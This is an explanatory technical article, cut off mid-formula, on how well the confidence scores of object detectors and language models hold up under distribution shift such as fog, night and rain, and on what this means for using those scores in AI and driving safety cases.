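# What object detector calibration teaches about trusting language models' confidence in safety cases

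## Confidence scores, calibration and safety cases

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds and labels things in a camera image or other sensor reading. A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Both can attach a confidence score to an output, a number from 0 to 1 that people read as the probability that the output is correct. A driving system can brake for a pedestrian detection scored 0.9 and ignore one scored 0.1. A company can release its chatbot's high-confidence answers and send the rest to staff.

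People who have to show that an object detector or language model is safe would like to rely on its confidence scores. They present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Whether a confidence score belongs in that argument depends largely on how reliable it remains when conditions change. Engineers have observed detectors in changing conditions, such as fog, night and unfamiliar cities, for longer than they have observed language models.

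### What a detector outputs

A detector takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each has a class label such as "pedestrian", a confidence score and a bounding box. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) describes the box by its centre position, width and height. A detection counts as correct only if its label is right and its box sufficiently overlaps the box around a real object. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

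A score of 0.8 on a pedestrian detection should mean an 80% chance that a pedestrian is there, in roughly that place. The tester decides how closely the predicted box must overlap the true one. If she requires a tighter overlap, more detections count as wrong, and scores that were calibrated under the looser requirement become too high, even though the detector hasn't changed.

A second complication is that a detector gives no score to an object it misses. A program that sorts photographs into categories gives one scored answer per photograph, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a detector can declare any number of detections per image. For a car, a missed pedestrian is one of the worst possible errors, and perfectly calibrated scores on everything else would not reveal it.

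### Three kinds of confidence from a language model

Suppose someone asks a language model: "In what year did the first Tay Bridge collapse?" The correct answer is 1879, and the model gives it. There are three common ways to get a confidence score for that answer. (The figures below are invented for illustration.)

**Token probability.** A language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it writes "18" with probability 0.9 and then "79" with probability 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.72. Longer answers get smaller products because they have more factors, so researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.85 here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion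 in LLM Evaluation*, note that such choices affect the measured confidence even on simple multiple-choice questions.

**Stated confidence**, which papers call verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when the user asks how sure it is, such as "90%". The model generates this figure as text, and nothing in how the model works forces it to match the 0.72.

**Sampled confidence** is the share of answers that agree in meaning when a user asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation. If six of ten answers give 1879 and the others give different years, the score is 0.6. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure of this kind and warns against comparing the answers letter by letter, since "1879" and "in December 1879" are the same answer.

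That gives one answer three scores, or four with the length correction. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), which collected 27 methods of estimating a language model's confidence, sorts them into the same three families. It is not settled which family is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that favour stated confidence, token probability and sampled agreement respectively, and shows that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers. A claim that "the model's confidence is reliable" is therefore incomplete without the kind of confidence and how it was extracted. Users and downstream programs often see only the text, so they have to rely on stated confidence or sample repeatedly, which takes more compute.

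### Calibration, and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. The usual illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the truth and P̂ for the confidence,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

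This is a property of a population of outputs. No single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

A tester has only finitely many outputs, so she sorts them into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs in it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

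Here n is the number of outputs, M is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of outputs in bin m. The terms acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A perfect score is zero.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 800 with a score of 0.95 and 200 with a score of 0.6. It gets 760 of the first group (95%) and 120 of the second (60%) correct. Accuracy equals the score in both groups, so the ECE is zero.

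ECE depends on the number of bins, and uninformative scores can still produce a low value. The 1,000 answers above are 88% correct overall, so a system that gave every answer a score of 0.88 would also have an ECE of zero, but its scores would be useless for telling good answers from bad. The 2025 review of calibration metrics raises a further problem for detectors, which produce many detections with confidence near zero. When those low scores are accurate, they can pull down the average gap even if the few detections that matter are badly miscalibrated.

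The Brier score catches the lazy system. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. For the original scores it comes to 0.086, and for the flat 0.88 to 0.106.

The flat scores lack discrimination, the ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Testers measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original scores reach 0.77 and the flat ones 0.5. Calibration can also change while discrimination stays the same. Halving every score leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged, but a given score then corresponds to a different rate of correct outputs.

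### What a shift does to the numbers

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train, tune or test a system and the data it receives in use. The cause may be weather, a new city, a new kind of user or the passage of time. Suppose the questions in the example become harder and fewer of the answers are right, but the system still gives 800 answers a score of 0.95 and 200 a score of 0.6.

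| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 800 answers at 0.95 | 760 (95%) | 560 (70%) |
| Correct among the 200 answers at 0.6 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Average confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.274 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Errors among answers accepted at a threshold of 0.9 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

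The new ECE is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24. The last row matters more for safety. An operator accepts outputs with confidence above a threshold and rejects those below it or passes them to a person. With a threshold of 0.9, she accepts the same 800 answers as before and her screen looks the same, but six times as many of those answers are wrong.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores to match its accuracy on labelled examples held out from training. Guo and colleagues made the subject prominent in deep learning. They compared an old five-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories. The modern network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for the old one, and it tended to be overconfident.

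"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" offers a plausible mechanism for overconfidence but doesn't claim to have established the cause. Training rewards a network for putting high probability on the right label. Once the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can improve its training score further only by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, this late phase of training reduced the error rate on test images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse, which a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss.

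Temperature scaling, one of three standard repair methods, divides the network's raw outputs (logits) by a single number T before the network converts them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction without changing the ranking of the labels, so the predicted label stays the same. Guo and colleagues found that this adjustment cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

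Platt scaling replaces the raw output z with σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and a and b are fitted to held-out data. For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the original score rises. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the correction. This flexibility did not help much in the 2017 tests, where the same 110-layer network had an ECE of 4.99% after isotonic regression.

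Correcting the shift in the table means lowering scores of 0.95 to 0.70 and scores of 0.6 to 0.4. If each score is a single yes-or-no probability, temperature scaling cannot do this, because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. Platt scaling can, with a at about 0.49 and b at about −0.61, and so can isotonic regression. Either method returns ECE to zero, but 36% of the answers are still wrong. No answer now clears the threshold of 0.9, so the system sends them all to a person. That may well be the right result, although the operator hoped for a different one.

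Even that requires labelled examples from the new conditions. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) explains that such corrections rest on this assumption, which a change in the inputs breaks. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across different settings, reports that shift often breaks detectors' calibration, leaving them overconfident or underconfident by amounts that vary with class, size and region. Recalibrating without labels from the new setting is difficult, so an engineer who can correct the scores for fog she has sampled may not be able to correct them for fog she hasn't.

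### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry, and stresses that engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until decommissioning. Safety cases have only recently been applied to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case directly from a Ministry of Defence standard.

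*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three elements of a common way to build a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some property of the system. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence justifies the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also includes the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument is valid. Distribution shift can take a system outside that scope, because a calibration test in clear daylight supports a claim only about clear daylight.

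*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a traffic cone detector as a small example. One claim in the safety argument concerns the detector's performance. The evidence is a test in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall (the share of real objects found) of 95.66%. The method converts those counts into a degree of belief in the claim, 0.9558, and an uncertainty of 0.0008, which is low because the sample is large. The paper then adds more uncertainty by hand, because the test data might be poor. The resulting confidence in the claim is held by the people making the argument and comes from labelled tests, not from the scores that the detector attaches to individual cones.

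### Three roles for a confidence score

A safety case could rely on a system's own scores in three ways: to decide at run time which outputs to accept, to sign off finished work, or to estimate how often failure or harm occurs. Each use places different requirements on the scores.

The most familiar use of confidence scores is run-time acceptance, where a system acts on an output only if its confidence clears a threshold. Guo and colleagues give the example of a car that relies more on its other sensors when its detector cannot confidently tell whether there is an obstacle ahead. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) refines the idea by letting the car accept more or less uncertainty according to the risk of the situation. The safety claim is then that at most a given fraction of accepted outputs are wrong. A good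 ECE does not establish this, because if only 2% of outputs clear the threshold and their confidence is 0.3 too high, they add just 0.006 to the ECE. Rejecting outputs can also be dangerous in a detector, since discarding a low-scoring detection of a real pedestrian means missing the pedestrian. A language model's rejected answer can usually wait for a human to review it, but a car at speed has less time.

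A sign-off is a single judgement about a long piece of work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks AI agents how likely a coding task is to succeed. The user asks before the work starts, while another agent is doing it, and after the code is finished. If the final estimate is high enough, the code could be released without human review. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a far more ambitious version, the "deference" argument, in which credible AI advisors assert that other AI systems are safe. The argument requires those advisors to have demonstrated superb judgment and calibration in a variety of contexts.

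That requirement is hard to meet because checking a high confidence score takes many results. Suppose a reviewer wants to check that work signed off at 0.99 fails no more than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 jobs, so she needs roughly 300 comparable jobs without a failure before she can rule out a higher failure rate. An agent that answers trivia can complete that many in an afternoon, but for large software projects, or judgements about whether a new AI system is safe, 300 comparable cases with known outcomes may not exist.

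The remaining role for confidence scores is estimating a failure rate without labeling new data. If a system is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so its failure rate is one minus its average confidence. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) tested this for image classifiers on new data and found that average confidence was higher than accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) instead picks a score threshold on the original data so that the share of examples above it equals the known accuracy. The share of new examples above that threshold is the predicted accuracy.

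Such methods can work when the scores change with accuracy, which they don't in the table above. Average confidence is 0.88 before and after the shift, so the predicted failure rate stays at 12% while the real one triples to 36%. Since the two sets of scores are identical, no formula that uses only the scores could detect the difference in accuracy.

A system's failure rate also doesn't establish how often it causes harm. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety objective that keeps the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Supporting such a claim requires knowing how likely the system's outputs are to be correct, but also how often it acts, which errors lead to injury, and what else might stop them. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots and other machines that act in the world, adds that a model can be confident in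 its reading of an instruction and still ignore a safety rule of the workspace.

Perception engineers met these problems first because a driving system acts on a detector's output immediately, with nobody checking each detection. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, by Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch (2020), lists "unreliable confidence information" among nine safety concerns. Reliable scores would let a car hand control to the driver, start an emergency manoeuvre or give more weight to another sensor, and the paper calls such information "a vital enabler of a safety argument". It also warns that some common networks can produce arbitrarily high probabilities for inputs far from their training data.

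Language model developers publish less about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration measurements in any of them, although every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks. They describe the review as an illustration, not a full survey.

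## Camera detectors in fog, at night and in other cities

Researchers measured the effect of distribution shift on image classifiers before they measured it on detectors. Classifiers are easier to study because each photograph gets one label and one score. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. When distortion makes a classifier less accurate, engineers want its confidence to fall too, so that the rest of the system can detect the problem.

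In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling, the one-number correction that had worked so well for Guo and colleagues, kept the ECE low only under mild distortion, though it was still better than no correction. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, although five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the extra capacity of an ensemble does not explain its advantage.

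They also tested the classifiers on images from none of the training categories. For example, they gave networks trained on handwritten digits images from a collection that contained no digits. With most of the methods, the networks assigned high confidence to incorrect labels.

Artificial distortions are convenient because the experimenter controls how strong they are, but results from them don't always carry over to real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue samples. Ensembles were again among the most effective methods. Classifiers that started from a large pretrained model were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, with or without a shift.

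The newer study is more encouraging about recalibration. For a single network, recalibration worked best when the examples used for it included a small number of images unrelated to the task. These were photographs of textures, even when the task was reading chest X-rays. Methods designed for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones that also used these images. But better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the original kind of data, so an engineer may have to choose which conditions matter more.

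### Objects without a score

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023), from the UK company Five AI, presents a broader test for detectors, based on a task called self-aware object detection. The detector first accepts or rejects each image. If it accepts, it must return accurate detections with calibrated scores, even when conditions change.

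The driving version uses detectors trained on nuImages, a collection of street scenes, and tests them on BDD45K, 45,000 images from different cities and cameras. It also tests them on versions of those images with artificial fog, snow, blur and other corruptions. Another 110,000 images contain no pedestrians, vehicles or bicycles, and the detector is supposed to refuse them.

Refusal worked well. The rule averages the three highest detection scores in an image and refuses the image if the average is too low. With Faster R-CNN, a long-established detector, this average separated street scenes from unrelated images with an AUROC of 0.973, much better than the result for the digit classifiers. Oksuz and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In training, a detector processes perhaps a thousand times as many image regions without an object as regions with one, and this discourages high scores on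 unfamiliar things.

However, the rule applies to the whole image, so three clearly visible parked cars are enough for a street scene to be accepted, even if the detector has missed the cyclist between them.

Missed objects were the main problem. The researchers set each detector's threshold on nuImages, at the value that best balanced misses, false detections and poorly fitting boxes, and then used it on BDD45K. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) report in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that one Faster R-CNN variant missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its detections were wrong. A box needed an overlap of just 0.1 with a real object to count as a match, so strict matching doesn't explain the misses.

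At those rates, for every 1,000 real objects, the detector finds 419, misses 581 and makes about 64 false detections. Someone looking only at the output sees about 483 detections, 87% of them correct, which looks like a decent system. Perfect recalibration would bring the average score to 0.87 but wouldn't help with the 581 missed objects, which have no score in the output.

Some of the missed objects may have had a box that scored just below the threshold, and a lower threshold would recover them. Others had no matching box at any score. Taylor and colleagues found that a newer detector, YOLOv8x, still missed 11 to 18% of objects when they kept every box with a score of at least 0.001. Adjusting scores can't recover these objects, and an engineer can find them only by comparing the output with images that people have labelled.

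A calibration measure can improve even as the output gets worse. Oksuz and colleagues added fake one-pixel detections, each with a score of 0, to Faster R-CNN's output until there were 500 detections per image. Because those scores were accurate, the measured calibration error fell from 15.1 to 0.9, although the real detections stayed the same.

Something similar happened without any trickery when they corrupted the BDD45K images. Their calibration measure compares the confidence score with the share of detections that are correct, multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. If 90% of a group of detections are correct and their boxes overlap the real objects by 0.8 on average, the score should be 0.72. For a recalibrated Faster R-CNN, the average gap fell from 9.5 points on the ordinary images to 7.2 on the corrupted ones, while a combined measure of misses, false detections and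 poor boxes rose from 73.1 to 83.0, where 100 is the worst. The detector could reject the most severely corrupted images, so the two sets are not quite comparable, but an operator who tracked only calibration would have thought the detector was improving.

### Recalibration against special training

Developers can improve a detector's scores in two main ways. They can fit a correction after training, such as the Platt scaling or isotonic regression described earlier, or add a calibration term to the loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. In 2022, Munir and colleagues proposed such a loss, called TCD, with shifted conditions in mind. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) introduced another and reported that it beat strong alternatives on familiar and unfamiliar data.

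Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, argue that the usual comparisons were unfair to temperature scaling, which takes less computation than special training methods. The common protocol measured accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image but calibration only on detections that scored above 0.30, whereas a car would use the same threshold for both. The ranking also depended on the choice of 0.30. Cal-DETR, the best of the special training methods, came first at that threshold, but temperature scaling beat it at all the others tested.

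Earlier studies had also customarily fitted the correction on images from a different collection than the test images. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, an untreated detector had a calibration error of 12.8, measured with the detection version of ECE, which ignores how well a correct box fits. Isotonic regression fitted on a different photograph collection raised the error slightly, to 14.2. Fitting it on held-out COCO images instead reduced the error to 1.3, compared with 8.7 for Cal-DETR. A correction fitted under one set of conditions can therefore be worse than no correction under another, even when both image collections consist of ordinary photographs.

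The third problem was that much of the special loss's apparent benefit came from comparing it with ordinary detectors that hadn't been trained properly. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, researchers had been using a training schedule designed for a collection about 40 times larger. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained for longer and on larger images, the ordinary detector's error fell from 13.8 to 2.9, slightly better than Cal-DETR's 4.0 under the same schedule.

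They then repeated the comparison with a stricter measure, under which a score should equal the overlap between the predicted box and a real object, or zero if no object is there. They fitted the corrections only on clear, uncorrupted Cityscapes images.

| Calibration error (lower is better) | Clear | Corrupted | Foggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated detector | 20.3 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| TCD | 16.8 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
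| *Bridging Precision and Confidence* | 23.8 | 28.1 | 24.7 |
| Cal-DETR | 21.3 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0 | 16.4 | 10.0 |

In fog, isotonic regression cut the error from 18.5 to 10.0, while all three special training methods left it higher than in the untreated detector. The comparison somewhat favours recalibration, because the team fitted its corrections to the same quantity that the table measures. Elsewhere in the paper, Platt scaling fitted to one definition of calibration made the scores worse under another. Still, a correction learned in clear weather carried over to fog, which the 2019 classifier results gave no reason to expect.

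The fog in Foggy Cityscapes is synthetic, though. It was rendered onto clear photographs, so the streets, cameras and objects are the same. On a different collection of natural photographs, isotonic regression raised the error slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2. The team expected this because they had fitted the correction only to the original kind of data.

Fog also still made detection worse after recalibration. With isotonic regression, the combined measure of misses, false detections and poorly placed boxes rose from 56.8 in clear weather to 69.5 in fog, compared with 69.4 in fog without it. Because the measure combines the three kinds of error, we can't tell how much of the increase came from badly placed boxes and how much from missed objects. Recalibration left the confidence scores better calibrated for the remaining boxes, but detection was about as poor as before.

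Special training may still have a use. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on detecting people who appear tiny in infrared drone footage, takes the result to mean that such training is worthwhile only if it targets something that later rescaling can't recover. Its example is the definition of a correct detection. When a person is only a few pixels wide, a small error in the box's position can remove most of its overlap with the true box, and training then treats a useful detection as a mistake.

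### A threshold for each kind of weather

Five AI's researchers set their thresholds once, on data like the training data, and gave no guarantee about the share of objects missed in fog. Taylor and colleagues try to give one without changing the detector, YOLOv8x. They choose its threshold by conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to keep an expected loss within a set limit. Here the loss is the fraction of objects in an image that the detector misses, and the limit is 20%.

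The method needs n labelled images from the relevant conditions. For each possible threshold τ, let R̂(τ) be the average fraction of objects missed in those images, and let α be the budget. The chosen threshold is

$$\hat{\tau} = \max\left\{\tau : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

The term 1/(n+1) covers the worst case for the next, unseen image, in which the detector misses everything in it. With 100 labelled images and a budget of 20%, the average miss rate on those images must be 19.2% or lower. The formula selects the highest threshold that meets this condition, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

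The guarantee holds on average over images, and it assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning roughly that it could just as well have been one of them. Fog breaks this assumption if the labelled images come from mixed weather. On a foggy morning every frame is foggy, so the driver faces the miss rate for fog rather than the average over all weather.

Taylor and colleagues tested this on DAWN, a small collection of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. The miss rate in fog exceeded the allowed limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data into calibration and test images. A separate threshold for each kind of weather lowered the miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4% in all of them, but the detector then raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

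Night was much harder. On BDD100K, the larger driving collection from which BDD45K was drawn, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Setting separate thresholds for night brought the miss rate back within the 20% budget but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. For comparison, a BDD45K image contains about 12 labelled objects on average. A car that braked for every false alarm would keep stopping, so meeting the budget at night is little evidence that the detector is usable there.

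The budget is also loose. One object in five is a lot to miss, even though a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames and the car may have other sensors. Misses in successive frames of the same fog are unlikely to be independent, so the chance of missing the pedestrian in all of them shrinks more slowly than it would if they were. Changing the threshold can't meet a much tighter budget, because 11 to 18% of objects go undetected at any threshold. The car also has to select the right threshold for the weather, and the team's attempts to recognise the weather from the camera image did not isolate fog.

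A fixed miss budget leaves the number of false alarms to chance. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) lets the user set separate budgets for the two kinds of error. Taylor and colleagues propose an exchange rate instead. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is the better choice when

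$$1 - p \le \lambda p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 10, the detector should keep every box with at least a 1-in-11 chance (9.1%) of being real. This rule works only if p, the estimated chance that a box is real, is calibrated near that threshold. Taylor and colleagues estimate p with a separate model trained on 21,831 labelled BDD100K images. The model uses the detector's score along with details such as box size and how crowded the scene is. On other BDD100K images, its expected calibration error (ECE) was just 0.11 percentage points.

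In DAWN fog, however, boxes near the 9.1% cut were real 17% of the time. If boxes just below the cut are real about as often, dropping one carries an expected loss of 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 from misses, while keeping it carries an expected loss of 0.83 from false alarms. The rule then drops boxes that are worth keeping at the user's exchange rate. A nearly perfect ECE on one collection did not show this problem.

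Taylor and colleagues plan to apply conformal risk control to λ, which would restore a limit on misses in each kind of weather, and to test whether recalibrating separately for fog fixes the probabilities. They haven't yet reported the full evaluation. One early result complicates the case for weather-specific thresholds. When they combined misses and false alarms using fixed weights, the total with separate thresholds was 0.98 to 1.03 times the total with a single threshold. Separate thresholds can hold the miss rate steady, but the additional false alarms offset the benefit of the avoided misses.

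### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

The same change in conditions can make one detector overconfident, because its accuracy falls faster than its confidence, and another underconfident, because its confidence falls faster. On the same BDD45K images, before recalibration, Faster R-CNN was overconfident and ATSS, another common detector, was underconfident. One likely reason is that ATSS multiplies its label score by a score for box quality, and the product of two numbers below 1 is smaller than either.

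A single detector can also be underconfident in some predictions and overconfident in others. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) examined the processing that turns a network's raw predictions into a final list of detections. In its example with Faster R-CNN, this processing left the probabilities for real object classes too low and the probability for "background" (nothing of interest) too high. The usual tests miss the second error because they leave out background predictions.

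Whether a detector counts as overconfident also depends on how closely the tester requires its boxes to fit the objects, so two papers can reach different conclusions from the same detections.

*Gradient Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2023) notes that overconfidence can make a car react to objects that don't exist, while underconfidence can make it overlook pedestrians and cyclists, which may well be worse. Lowering every confidence score in fog as a precaution would make the car miss more people if the threshold stayed the same.

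## A lidar rejection threshold carried into rain and far distance

Taylor and colleagues could set a separate camera threshold for each kind of weather because they had labelled images from each. An engineer with recordings only from clear days might set a threshold on those, use the same threshold in rain, and hope it still works. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), a preprint from Kempten University of Applied Sciences, offers a statistical test of whether the threshold still works.

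Their detector uses lidar (light detection and ranging), a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points, called a frame. They look only at cars, and they limit wrong detections, whereas Taylor and colleagues limited missed objects. A wrong detection can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily or misjudge where another car is.

### What the standards require

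A driving system can be dangerous even when its sensors and software work exactly as their makers intended. For example, it may mistake a road sign for a car. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers dangers that arise without a fault, including those caused by the shortcomings of AI-based algorithms, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

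The standard's central term is "triggering condition", a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever caused the mistake. A condition is only a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can have such an effect. Patel and Jung treat rain and far distance as potential triggering conditions and don't claim to show that either leads to a hazard.

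*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a process in which the manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. Its engineers then look for triggering conditions, estimate how likely the resulting hazards are, and modify the system if the risk exceeds the criterion. They can also derive performance targets for individual parts, for example a limit on how often a detector reports a car that doesn't exist. According to Patel and Jung, the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and doesn't cover any other.

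A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI components. Patel and Jung report that it covers AI systems that meet their safety requirements in only part of their input space, and that developers must identify such cases and report them to the team building the surrounding system. Developers can therefore legitimately report that a system works in clear weather, but someone has to establish the conditions under which that stops being true.

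ISO/PAS 8800 gives no detailed list of properties that a safe detector must have. ISO explains that AI applications are too varied and change too fast for one, so the document concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes someone has already turned the vehicle-level criterion into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. Patel and Jung don't solve this problem either, because they take the limit on wrong detections as given.

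Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard and triggering condition both use the term. Reconstructing the meaning from the standard's diagrams produces a circular definition, so anyone quantifying this risk first has to decide what to count. Patel and Jung count wrong detections, which are easier to define but further from an actual injury, because tracking, other sensors and motion planning all come between the detector and the brakes.

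### Four networks and their disagreements

The detector is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, a common design for lidar. Patel and Jung trained one ensemble on KITTI and another on nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives. The networks in each ensemble differ only in their random starting points. The ensemble reports a car if at least three of its networks place overlapping boxes, and it averages those boxes into one.

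It then computes two indicators of uncertainty. They run in the opposite direction to a confidence score, so a high value means that the detection is doubtful. The spatial indicator measures how much the boxes disagree about the car's position and size. With b for a box, m for the number of networks that supplied one, and IoU for intersection over union (the overlap measure from camera detection, here in three dimensions), it is

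$$u_s = 1 - \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathrm{IoU}(b_k, b_l),$$

which is one minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes. The existence indicator is one minus the average confidence of the four networks:

$$u_e = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k.$$

Suppose the four networks give a car confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the existence indicator is 0.2. If the last network doesn't detect the car, its confidence counts as zero and the indicator rises to 0.375. When only three networks detect an object, the indicator is at least 0.25, even if all three confidences are 1.

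The networks first vote on which detections to keep, and the system then rejects any remaining detection whose indicator exceeds a threshold. The detections that pass the vote match 85.8% of the labelled cars on KITTI but only 39.8% on nuScenes. The labelled cars include ones that are far away or mostly hidden. The nuScenes networks also completed only about half of their usual training schedule, so the nuScenes results describe a rather weak detector.

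### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Patel and Jung limit the false acceptance proportion, which is the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame, averaged over frames. This can differ a lot from the share of wrong detections among all accepted detections across frames. If one frame has ten accepted detections, one of them wrong, and another frame has a single accepted detection that is also wrong, the average over frames is 55%, but only 2 of the 11 detections (18%) are wrong.

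To set the threshold they use *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a method that treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. The engineer fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance and begins with the strictest. For each, she supposes that the true proportion is above the limit α and asks how surprising her labelled frames would be in that case. With n frames and an observed average of Â, the p-value is

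$$p = \min\left\{e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat{A},\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e\cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat{A}\rceil\big)\right\},$$

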